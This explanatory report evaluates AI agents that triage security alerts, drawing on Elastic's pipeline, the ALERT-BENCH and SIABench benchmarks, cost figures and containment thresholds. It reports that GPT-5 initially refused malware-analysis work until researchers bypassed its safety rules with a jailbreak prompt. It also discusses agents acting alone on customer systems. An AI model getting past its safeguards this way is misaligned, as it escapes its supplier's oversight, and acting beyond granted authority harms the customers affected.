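Chuvakin, who works for the SIEM vendor Google Cloud, makes the fullest case for central storage and expects the typical SIEM of 2027 to be about "90% centralized / 10% federated". Chuvakin argues that federated search is too messy for many customers to run well and fails many compliance tests. One integrated product is faster and easier to support, and the customer has a single company to complain to when it breaks. Elastic's *From tool procurement to platform architecture* adds that connections between separate products are brittle and can fail during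 an incident.

In *Log Centralization*, Chuvakin (2023) expected central storage to last wherever it could, with some distributed collection and analysis added. He also led a SANS webcast that started from the difficulty of gathering logs from several clouds in one place, given the volume, transfer fees and storage costs. He says that separating a SIEM into parts has succeeded at a very small number of very large companies with strong engineering teams. The Fortune 50 customers that Mave claims to have roughly fit that description. Mave is betting that a ready-made product can replace most of the engineering, which would open the approach to smaller companies too.

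Federation seems well suited to investigating an alert that some tool has already raised, but least suited to replacing long-term records and continuous detection. A customer can keep a SIEM for those jobs and let the agent query it as one more source. Mave can also send results back to a SIEM, which suits this setup. The customer saves on storage only if it sends less data to the SIEM, and it must then rely on the other tools to keep what it may need later.

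### How Elastic's own security team does it

Elastic has published unusually detailed accounts of the AI agents that its security team uses on tens of thousands of alerts a month, though the posts are also marketing because Elastic sells the software. Unlike Mave's platform, the agents mostly search logs that Elastic has already gathered in its own central store. They rarely wait for another vendor's API, so their speed reflects favorable conditions.

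The process starts without AI. For alerts that involve a network address, Elastic runs up to 16 fixed queries to see whether the address belongs to the company or its staff. One looks for a recent low-risk sign-in from the same address that used phishing-resistant authentication. If a query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert immediately. These checks take little compute, are predictable, and can't be manipulated by text planted in a log. In the designer's case, the thief's address would have matched nothing, so the alert would have stayed open. But a thief who worked through the designer's own laptop could have passed the sign-in check, and no model or analyst would then have looked at the alert unless someone later reviewed the closed ones.

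For the alerts that remain, the workflow queries more than 20 sources for background, such as the user's job, usual devices and other alerts from the past 72 hours. An initial triage agent reads this material and gives a verdict with a confidence level. If the agent is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, the workflow closes it, typically within a minute of the alert. This step uses about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure and bill a model's use.

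All other alerts become cases, and the workflow sends each one to the relevant specialist agents. Separate agents cover Windows, Mac and Linux computers, each major cloud, and the identity system. The Mac agent, for example, has 120 seconds to identify the program that started the suspicious one, trace up to two earlier programs in the chain, and note unusual files and connections. It must not say whether the activity is malicious, so that its assessment does not influence the other agents.

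A final review agent reads the whole case and gives the verdict. It can consult Elastic's library of threat research but cannot search the company's logs. This keeps its conclusions tied to the collected evidence, but it also means the agent cannot fill gaps left by the specialists. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a different design, in which the final judge can demand another round of investigation and specify the missing evidence.

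Elastic says the pipeline has cut a 30-minute investigation to under three minutes. It says an experienced analyst typically needs 30 minutes for a complex alert, and that alerts the triage agent closes would take 15 minutes or more of manual work. It does not describe how it measured either figure. Elastic also acknowledges that a rule without the right label skips some checks, and that the system can miss cases a person would catch from context.

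In a later post, Elastic says it now gives its agents more context before they begin: the written instructions attached to each detection rule, personnel details such as whether the user has recently joined or is about to leave, and the reasons analysts gave for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. Elastic credits these changes with raising agreement between the AI's and analysts' verdicts from 60% to 92%. Mave could in principle query a customer's case system for the same kind of history, but this would help less if the customer's analysts don't record why they close cases.

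### What an AI investigation costs

The best public figures on cost also come from Elastic. In July 2026, Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* compared the specialist agents with one general agent that could load any of 14 sets of instructions, called skills, as needed. Nearly all the work ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The threshold alerts in the table fire when enough other alerts build up, and the Mac row covers only the specialist's part of the investigation.

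| Investigation | Specialist agents | One general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Windows alert | 113,000 tokens, $0.69 | 649,000 tokens, $3.42 |
| Threshold alert | 243,000 tokens, $1.48 | 722,000 tokens, $3.82 |
| Mac alert, specialist's part only | 43,000 tokens, $0.23 | 347,000 tokens, $1.65 |

Jewitt's headline saving of 5.7 times for Windows alerts is in tokens; in dollars, it is about five times. At 1,000 such investigations a day, the specialists would cost $20,700 a month and the general agent $102,600. Jewitt acknowledges that the comparison rests on few cases. The Mac test used four alerts, and the general agent's figures for the other two types come from five runs. The specialists' totals for those types are sums of each agent's median use and seem to omit the initial triage, which would add roughly 30 cents at similar rates.

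In the Mac test, the specialist also traced the suspicious program's ancestry in all four cases, while the general agent did so in only two. The specialist took 41 seconds, compared with 148 for the general agent. In more than half of its calls to the model, the general agent only deliberated and gathered no new evidence.

Each extra call adds a lot of input because it sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000 more, eight calls send a total of 136,000 input tokens and sixteen send 400,000, nearly three times as many.

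Elastic applied this reasoning in the third part of its series. One of its agents was told to aim for five to ten rounds and never exceed twelve, yet it consistently made 14 to 19 calls because it could always find one more thing to check. Elastic replaced the limit with three named steps and an instruction to give a verdict after the third, and the number of calls fell to between seven and nine. Elastic advises teams to check that quality holds after such a change, but for this agent it reports only the drop in calls.

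A short list of steps suits alerts that always need the same checks. It is riskier in a case like the designer's, where an agent that stopped after the file downloads would have found the attack but missed the stolen mail. A sensible compromise is to use few steps to rule out false positives and remove the limit once the evidence points to a real attack, since few alerts get that far.

Smaller models reduce the cost much further. Eilertsen and colleagues spent an average of less than ten cents a run over 100 runs with each commercial model they tested, though their system searched only half an hour of logs from one server. Using more tokens does not guarantee a better answer. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the five standard designs used between 5,075 and 33,438 tokens per alert, and the one that used the fewest was the most accurate of the five, while the one that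 used the most was the least accurate.

All these sums are small compared with the cost of an analyst. At an assumed $50 an hour, 30 minutes of an analyst's time costs $25, while a Windows alert that goes through Elastic's whole process costs about $1. The $1 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the agents and of having an analyst review the result.

Model costs could determine whether Mave makes money on a contract. A customer that pays $1 million a year and has 1,000 alerts a day brings in about $2.74 per alert. At $1 per investigation, models would take more than a third of that revenue, and at the general agent's $3.42, Mave would lose money on every alert. With 3,000 alerts a day, revenue falls to 91 cents per alert, and even the specialist design would lose money unless cheap fixed checks closed many alerts first. Mave has not disclosed its cost per investigation, or whether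 it or the customer pays for the models.

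## How accurate are AI agents at judging security alerts?

Mave says its system "can investigate 100% of alerts within minutes", which describes coverage and speed. A program could do the same by running one search per alert and then closing the alert, even if it missed every attack. The company also said in The Jerusalem Post that the system can filter false alarms and identify hostile activity, but it gave no error rate for either. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Mave's accuracy.

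Research on similar agents suggests that speed is the easier part of the claim to meet, since one experimental system took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert. Accuracy varies far more, and it depends on both how often an agent dismisses an attack and how often it escalates something harmless.

### When the agent has to find the evidence

The public test closest to Mave's task is ALERT-BENCH, which researchers at Virginia Tech, North Carolina State University and Google presented in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded logs that included a known attack through a working SIEM. Each agent received one alert, searched the SIEM for whatever else it needed, and then escalated or dismissed the alert. ExCyTIn-Bench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, also made agents query security logs, but it graded their answers to questions about an attack instead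 of their decisions on alerts.

The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Every agent in the main comparison used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search functions. The agents differed only in how they organized their reasoning. The last row of the table shows AIDA, the researchers' own design. The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct were calculated from other totals in the paper.

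| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
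| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) |
| AIDA | Uses separate agents to propose, challenge and decide | 7 (3%) |

Direct-Prompt judged about 93% of all alerts correctly and raised roughly one false alarm, but it missed 40% of the attack alerts. Its accuracy was still high because 82% of the alerts in the sample were harmless, so an agent that dismissed every alert would have been 82% accurate. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 93% accuracy for an agent that missed this many attacks.

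The agents' records show several causes of failure, including the misreading of empty search results described in the previous section. Across the five standard approaches, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. About 18% of the dismissed alerts were attacks, the same share as in the whole sample, so these dismissals were no more accurate than closing alerts at random.

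Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine's review stage corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, while Chain-of-Verification's corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted those it already had.

The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a wrong dismissal may never be reviewed. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five approaches, so the agents could have found most of the evidence they missed. Three attack alerts may have been impossible to judge from the log line alone, because they were identical to harmless entries except for the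 time and process number.

AIDA divides the work among three agents. A Strategist gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. An Adversary then checks the verdict and the evidence for errors or gaps, without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. A Judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searching. In one case the Strategist was 95% confident that seven successful mail logins in three minutes were an attack. The Adversary pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

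With this design, the agents missed seven attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones, at a cost of about 11 cents per alert. But the debate between agents does not explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times in the main test, each time canceling a false escalation, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist wanted to dismiss.

The improvement must therefore come from the Strategist, and probably from its instructions. These state that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, and that finding nothing in a search does not mean an alert is harmless. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. However, it raised five false alarms instead of one. The researchers did not test the five standard approaches with the same instructions. For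 a company like Mave, careful instructions and clean handling of search results may matter more than the number of agents.

The attack in the main test was also unusually easy to pick out. Two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample. A one-line filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. It would do badly, though, on a network where harmless programs often send faulty web requests. AIDA missed all three alerts from a scan for open services and one of the two from an intruder gaining administrator rights. ALERT-BENCH is therefore good evidence that a plausible agent can fail at a fairly simple task, but weaker evidence that AIDA would succeed at a hard one.

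AIDA's results on a second recording, with more varied attacks, are somewhat reassuring. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two of the 317 harmless ones. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a large sweep, so it found only the original alert. All three agents accepted this thin evidence. Separate agents can catch each other's faulty reasoning, but they can all miss an attack if none of them retrieves the right records.

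Accuracy also depended heavily on the model. The researchers ran AIDA on the 300-alert sample with five models that have downloadable weights. Llama 3.1 8B caught 9% of the attack alerts, while Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model of about the same size, caught 93% and matched GPT-4.1's overall score. Gemma 4 31B caught them all, but more than a third of its escalations were false. Mave has not named its models, so even a buyer who knew its design in detail could not infer its accuracy from these results.

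### When the evidence comes with the alert

Agents do much better when somebody has already found the relevant evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SIABench, a benchmark from Concordia University and Canada's defense research agency. In its triage test, four models had to decide whether each of 135 network alerts was real. Each alert came with a recording of about 10,000 packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. The table combines the test's two datasets.

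| Model | Attacks recognized, of 55 | Harmless alerts recognized, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are newer than GPT-4.1, which may explain part of the difference from the ALERT-BENCH results. The SIABench models also did not have to decide where to look, which is where many ALERT-BENCH investigations went wrong. The network recordings come from public datasets, one from 2017, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of them.

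SIABench also includes a harder test, based on exercises from platforms that train junior analysts. It has 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which address scanned the network or which program stole the passwords. The agent can run forensic tools on network recordings, copies of a computer's memory, suspicious files and logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models tested, correctly answering an average of 82% of the questions per incident. GPT-5 averaged 81%. But Claude answered every question correctly in only eight incidents, and GPT-5 in five.

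The gap comes mostly from errors compounding across the roughly nine questions in each incident. A model with an 82% chance of answering each question correctly would get all nine right only about 17% of the time if its errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster, partly because later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic can't determine what the document does. These errors matter for Mave because it promises a full account of each incident as well as a verdict, and an agent can correctly identify an alert as malicious but miss a second infected computer.

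Jajodia and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. The older Llama models repeated the same commands until they ran out of turns, and GPT-4o gave up on about a quarter of all questions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up. Most of their failures were confident wrong answers, which made up 15% of all questions for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude. These failures are harder for a SOC to catch, because an analyst can see that an agent has given up, but a confident wrong answer looks like a correct one.

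GPT-5 also refused some of the work at first because its safety rules flagged the material as a policy violation. The researchers got it through every incident with a "jailbreak" prompt, a known way to bypass such rules. A commercial product would need a more dependable arrangement with the model's supplier, since an agent that refuses to examine malware is of little use in an investigation.

To check whether the models had memorized published solutions, the researchers added exercises released after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of these questions correctly, compared with 71% on the main benchmark, and GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%. The researchers emphasize that the two models' ranking stayed the same. Harder exercises could explain the lower scores, but so could some memorization. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on a separate, mostly easy set,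 which is too small to show whether memorization affected the results.

None of these studies tested a leading commercial model from 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. GPT-4o averaged 58% on SIABench's incidents and GPT-5 averaged 81%, so current models would very likely score higher still. A stronger model should write better queries and give up less often, but it would still have no information about a planned maintenance job that nobody recorded.

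Eilertsen and colleagues tested the Norwegian workflow described earlier both with and without log searches. They used one half-hour period that contained an attack and one that did not, and ran each 100 times with each of four small or older models. Given only the alert and a summary of events, the models did not recognize the attack in any of 400 runs. When they could search the logs, they recognized it in 370. This is good evidence that searching the logs turned up useful information, though the paper does not report how often the searches themselves succeeded.

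The models gave fewer definite verdicts on the harmless period. In 400 runs they called it benign 226 times, malicious twice and uncertain 172 times. GPT-5-mini accounted for 100 of the uncertain verdicts. It caught the attack every time but never called the harmless activity benign. If a person reviews every uncertain alert, an agent like this saves no work even though it misses no attacks, at least on cases like these two. The researchers argue, reasonably, that an uncertain verdict is better than a wrong one, but a product's accuracy figure should count every uncertain alert as one a person still has to handle.

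### What the error rates mean over a day

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. An agent that catches 95% of attacks and clears 98% of harmless alerts will find an average of 9.5 attacks a day and wrongly dismiss one every two days. It will also escalate 2% of the 990 harmless alerts, or about 20 a day. That leaves analysts with about 29 alerts to examine each day, roughly a third of them real.

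The same agent's results vary greatly with how common attacks are. The table's first row uses roughly the share of attacks in ALERT-BENCH's main sample, and the last row uses the share the Illinois supercomputing center found in its network alerts.

| Real alerts per 1,000 | Real alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 171 | 16 | 91% |
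| 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| 0.1 | about 0.1 | 20 | about 0.5% |

Axelsson's point about rare attacks therefore applies to AI agents too, and a buyer can't assume that an agent's precision on a benchmark, the share of its escalations that are real, will hold in its own SOC. About 95% of AIDA's escalations in the main test were real. In a SOC that got 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, the same error rates would lower that share to about 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 7 of SIABench's 80 harmless alerts, and at that rate it would make about 87 false escalations a day in the same SOC.

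An agent can miss an alert and still catch the attack, because one intrusion often sets off several alerts. AIDA missed seven alerts in its main test, but it escalated 218 others from the same attack, so an analyst would have learned of the intrusion. If an attack set off three alerts and the agent missed each one independently 5% of the time, it would miss all three in about one in 8,000 attacks. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the same missing log or mistaken assumption can spoil all three investigations. If a quiet attack sets off only one alert and the agent misses it, there are no others to reveal the attack.

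The agent should be compared with what human analysts manage now. Teams in Prophet Security's 2025 survey left about 40% of their alerts uninvestigated. If analysts investigated 600 of the 1,000 alerts at random and judged every one correctly, they would still miss an average of four of the ten real ones each day, eight times as many as the agent.

But people usually open the most severe alerts first instead of choosing at random, and in the Intezer data cited earlier, about 99% of confirmed incidents began with an alert graded above the lowest levels. If 99% of the real alerts were among the 600 that the team opened, the analysts would have to recognize 96% of them to match the agent. The SOC employees in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* judged only 83% of alarms correctly. At that rate, the team would miss nearly two of the ten real alerts each day. The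 agent would still do better, but by much less than in the comparison with random selection. An agent as weak as Direct-Prompt would miss four a day and do worse than the team.

The agent's clearer advantage is that it saves labor. At ten minutes per alert, examining 600 alerts takes 100 hours, and examining 29 takes about five. A team could use some of the saved time to check the agent's dismissals. The agent dismisses about 971 alerts a day, and only about one in 1,900 of those is real, so rechecking 100 at random would take almost 17 hours a day and find a missed attack about once every 19 days. Starting with alerts that the agent closed after searches that returned nothing would make more sense, because those decisions were poor in ALERT-BENCH.

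### Why a perfect score can mean little

In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested a small triage agent, built on a Mistral model, against fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. The agent recognized every attack and raised no false alarms, while the rules caught 75% of the attacks. The researchers conclude that such agents can reduce missed detections without adding false alarms. But the agent caught only one more attack than the rules did, because the rules can have caught exactly 75% only if four of the six alerts were attacks.

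Catching all four attacks is weak evidence of a low miss rate. An agent that misses a share *m* of all attacks has a (1 − *m*)⁴ chance of catching four in a row, which is still about 5% when *m* is 53%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on four attacks is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 53%. The two harmless alerts are even weaker evidence, since the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

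When a larger test finds no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by *n*. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on SIABench's 80 harmless alerts, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as nearly 4%. At that rate, the SOC with 1,000 alerts would have more than 35 false escalations a day. AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts in the second recording, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 22%.

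These limits assume that the cases are independent, but in security tests they often are not, so the number of distinct attacks in a test is more informative than the number of alerts or runs. The 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH's main sample came from a single campaign, and 126 of them came from the same kind of search for hidden web folders. An agent that handles one of these correctly will probably handle most of the others. The problem is more extreme in the Norwegian study, whose 800 runs with log searches cover only two situations. Those runs measure how consistently the models behave, but they provide little evidence of how the models would handle a different situation.

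A tester needs at least 59 independent attacks, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 5% of attacks. A limit of 1% requires 299. A SOC with 10 real alerts a day could collect 59 in a week, though several might come from the same intrusion. At the rate seen in Illinois, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would need more than a year and a half to collect 59. A short pilot at a company that sees few attacks can therefore show that an agent clears harmless alerts well, but it provides almost no evidence of how many attacks the agent misses.

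### What a fair test would measure

Evidence from working security operations centers is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI for alert screening by how realistic their evidence was, and only a small subset had evidence from production or the field. The best-known controlled trial is Microsoft's randomized trial of its own product, Security Copilot. Ndichu and colleagues class it as vendor or preprint evidence, which they rank below peer-reviewed trials with working analysts. Microsoft's interest in the result is one reason for caution. Another is that this kind of trial measures how well people work with an assistant, not how often an agent is right when it closes an alert alone. Mave's platform could be used to assist analysts or to close alerts alone, so a buyer would need both kinds of evidence.

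A buyer could get much of that evidence by running the platform alongside its own analysts for several weeks, with neither side seeing the other's verdicts. If the analysts see the agent's verdict first, they may accept it without checking. The alerts should date from after the vendor finished adjusting the system. The survey recommends splitting data by date in this way and reporting how performance changes over time, because networks and attack methods change.

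The buyer would also have to plant attacks, since real ones are too rare. The researchers who watched interns at a commercial SOC did this by replaying attacks into its sensors. Sixty varied attacks would be a reasonable minimum. They should include some that set off only one low-severity alert and some whose evidence is in a tool that keeps logs briefly or has an unreliable connection. Ordinary password guessing is a poor test because a fixed rule can catch it.

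The correct answers need to come from the people who planted the attacks and, for other alerts, from senior analysts who examine a sample in depth. Agreement with the SOC's usual verdicts is a weaker standard. Elastic reports that its AI and its analysts agree on 92% of cases, but that figure doesn't show who was right in the other 8%, or whether both were wrong in some of the 92%.

The two most useful results are the share of attacks the agent dismissed and the share of all alerts it passed to people, including the uncertain ones. For filtering systems, the survey suggests fixing the first number and then comparing how much each system shortens the queue. For example, a buyer might accept a miss rate of 2% and ask which product leaves analysts the least work at that rate. The test should also include simple alternatives, such as sorting by severity or applying a few fixed rules, because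 ALERT-BENCH showed that a crude filter can score well on a narrow sample.

Mave offers more than verdicts, so for each planted attack, the tester should also check whether the platform found every affected account and machine and put the events in the right order. Running some alerts several times would show whether the answer changes. Jajodia and colleagues repeated their incidents three times with two older models and found fairly stable scores overall, but GPT-4o's results varied more as the tasks got harder.

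Mave's promised record of each investigation would make a test like this easier to run. For each missed attack, a customer could see whether the agent never searched the right tool, searched it badly, or misread the evidence it found. Mave could fix a bad query, and perhaps a misreading, by changing its software. If the evidence was never logged, the customer would have to start logging it.

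## What can go wrong when the system can read and act on a customer's tools?

Mave's platform can act as well as write reports, so a mistake could do harm even if nobody relies on a wrong report. The company says in The Jerusalem Post that the platform can isolate a system or block a compromised identity under permissions and rules that the customer sets, and that it documents every query, decision and action. To do this, the platform needs credentials for the customer's security tools. Anyone who stole those credentials or misdirected their use would have the same powers.

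### Three levels of authority

A customer can give an agent three levels of authority over containment. At the most cautious level, the agent only recommends actions. For the designer's stolen session, it would report the theft and advise canceling the session, and an analyst would open the identity system and cancel it. At the second level, the agent prepares the cancellation, and the platform carries it out once an analyst clicks to approve it. At the third, the agent cancels the session on its own and tells the analysts afterward.

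The level can vary by action. A company might let the platform cancel sessions on its own, require approval before it isolates a laptop, and allow it only to make recommendations about payment servers. Mave does not appear to have published which actions it offers at each level or the default settings for new customers.

An agent that acts on a customer's tools, rather than only recommending actions, needs a credential that can make changes as well as read data. The platform holds that credential all the time, even while it waits for approval. If only the platform's own software enforces the approval step, a fault or an intruder there could bypass it. The customer is better protected if its identity system or endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool also requires a person's approval, though few tools make that convenient.

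### When acting at once pays

Suppose the agent has found signs of an attack and can either contain it now or wait for a person. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the harm an attacker would do during the wait, and *C* the cost of containing something harmless. Acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because the company pays *C* only when the agent is wrong. Waiting costs *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

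*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The rule assumes that containing a real attack adds no harm, since the team would have to do it eventually. It also assumes that containment works.

If isolating a harmless laptop costs $500 in lost work and help desk time, and a delay would let a real intruder do $50,000 of damage, the threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. For a payment server, a wrongful shutdown might cost $1 million in lost sales and a delay $2 million, which gives a threshold of 33%. The dollar figures are invented, but the threshold depends only on their ratio, and a delay costs 100 times as much as a mistake for the laptop but twice as much for the server.

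In the previous section's example, with 10 real alerts in 1,000, about 32% of the agent's escalations were real. Isolating every laptop it escalated would cost an average of $340 per escalation in mistakes and save an average of $16,000. Shutting down the payment server on the same evidence would cost an average of $680,000 and save $640,000, so waiting would be slightly better. At the rate of attacks seen in Illinois, only about 0.5% of the agent's escalations would be real, which is too few to justify isolating even a laptop. Automatic containment can therefore be worthwhile at one company but not at another, even if the product and its error rates are the same.

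The calculation treats each mistake as separate, but a faulty detection rule could flag 2,000 laptops in one morning. Isolating them all would cost far more than 2,000 times $500, because the company would stop working. Limiting how many actions the platform can take per hour without human approval guards against this.

Choosing a milder action may help more than improving the estimate of *p*. The platform could block only the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses instead of shutting the server off. If a mistake costs $20,000 and the block prevents half of the $2 million harm, the threshold falls from 33% to about 2%. Actions that expire after half an hour unless an analyst renews them also reduce the cost of a mistake, but an intruder may wait for them to expire.

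### How fast attackers move

The case for automatic action depends on what an attacker can do while the agent waits for a person. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint protection, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after first gaining access to move to another system. CrowdStrike describes this as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

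Alerts in Prophet Security's survey waited 55 minutes on average before anyone picked them up, so a typical intruder could have moved on before the investigation began. Still, the typical case is a better argument for fast investigation than for letting the agent act alone. If an alert fired as the intruder entered and an agent investigated it in three minutes, as Elastic says its pipeline does, an analyst would have about 26 minutes left to approve the containment. In the four-minute theft, the analyst would have had one minute. In the 27-second case, no investigation would have finished in time, so only a fixed rule that reacted immediately could have helped. An alert may also fire well after the first access, which would leave the analyst less time. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in showing that attackers are fast.

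A quick human response reduces *L*, which raises the threshold for the system to act alone. The table uses the earlier costs of wrongful containment and assumes a different amount of harm for each wait.

| Wait for a person | Laptop: harm from the wait | Laptop: threshold | Payment server: harm from the wait | Payment server: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | $5,000 | 9% | $200,000 | 83% |
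| One hour | $50,000 | 1% | $2 million | 33% |
| Overnight | $200,000 | 0.2% | $10 million | 9% |

A company should almost never let an agent shut down its payment server on its own if an analyst is on duty and answers within five minutes. The case for allowing it is much stronger, at least at night, when the analysts go home at six. Because the decision depends so directly on the SOC's response time, a customer should measure it before deciding how much authority to give the agent.

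### Can the agent's confidence serve as *p*?

Language models can attach a percentage to a verdict, but that percentage can be compared directly with the threshold only if the agent is calibrated. This means that about 90% of the alerts it rates as 90% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks. Nothing guarantees this, because a model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer. The agent in ALERT-BENCH that put the chance of an attack at 95%, when a mail program had probably just reconnected, is one reason for caution. No public study appears to have checked the calibration of a commercial SOC agent.

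Even a calibrated agent's probabilities can be misleading when it moves to a new customer. Suppose a vendor tested it on a sample in which half the alerts were attacks, and nine in ten of the alerts it rated 90% likely to be attacks were real. Because the odds started even, the evidence behind those ratings favors an attack by 9 to 1. In a SOC where one alert in 100 is real, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them only to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. That is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low to justify shutting down the payment server.

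A customer can do better by counting outcomes instead of taking the percentage at face value. It would group past alerts by the agent's stated confidence, have senior analysts establish which were real, and use the share of real alerts in each group as *p*. This takes many cases. If 33 of 100 past alerts with the same stated confidence were real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 43%, a range that includes the payment server's threshold. Few companies will ever have 100 investigated alerts about one critical server. For laptops the estimate can be much rougher, since wrongly isolating one costs only $500.

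An attacker can also influence the evidence. Someone who knows that a company's platform shuts down a server above a certain level of suspicion could create suspicious activity on purpose to cause an outage. The threshold rule does not account for this, which is a good reason to require approval for the most important systems even when the rule would let the platform act alone.

### Over-reliance on the agent's verdicts

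Requiring approval helps only if the approver actually checks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three "red teamers" who attack their own organizations to test them, and six managers or security chiefs. All had used language models. In sessions that averaged 79 minutes, the participants proposed uses for the models, rated the impact and feasibility of each use, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. They also rated five risks chosen by the researchers: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

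Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants feared that analysts would accept a wrong verdict and let an attack through. Before language models, their main complaint was false positives. One security chief said they had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

The participants mostly blamed people for this, not the models. Tired or hurried analysts accept answers as a shortcut, and junior analysts trust the answers more than senior ones do. Sharing a decision with a machine also makes people feel less responsible for it. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well in daily use, people skip reviews because skipping is easier, until the model is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output.

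They disagreed about automatic response. One analyst considered it too risky, while another thought delay was the bigger danger because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That reasoning follows the threshold rule. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a language model to triage "impossible travel" alerts, the kind that opened the accountant's case. Overall, only a minority would trust a model to decide alone, and most wanted models to err on the side of false positives.

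These are opinions, and the study did not measure how often analysts missed attacks. Most participants were Western European, and more than half came through the researchers' own network or other participants' suggestions. Showing people a list of risks may also have made those risks seem larger. Participants mostly discussed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which have improved a great deal since the first interviews. One manager complained that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about normal operations. A platform that can look up the backup schedule might avoid that mistake.

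Over-reliance is less likely to fade as models improve. As one engineer argued, it would not matter if errors never occurred, but it can get worse as errors become rare. An analyst who approves ten containments a day and finds a third of them wrong has good reason to read each one. If only one in 200 is wrong, the analyst sees a mistake about once every 20 working days and may well have stopped reading by then.

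The countermeasures that participants proposed fall into a few groups:

- People check the work. An analyst reviews the output before it takes effect, or two people have to agree.
- A different model looks for errors in the answer.
- The agent gets smaller tasks and more information about the company, so that it makes fewer mistakes to begin with.
- The output includes sources, reasoning or a confidence level.
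- The organization sets rules for using the models, trains its staff and tests the system regularly.

Many of these measures were mainly plans. Nearly every participant mentioned the idea of having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers, but only one SOC had done it. Participants also recommended running models on their own hardware to prevent leaks, although 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOCs.

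Explanations may even make over-reliance worse, because a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which analysts rarely used a SOC tool with built-in explanations, and the tool did not make them more accurate. It also cites an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or added errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help could be more readable and consistent, and took less effort. Analysts in other research preferred to hand over low-risk tasks first and extend the machine's authority gradually. Hahn and Mamoon spent six months inside a multinational company's SOC building tools with its staff, and saw skepticism turn into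 regular use. This shows that analysts can come to trust a tool, but not that they trust it the right amount.

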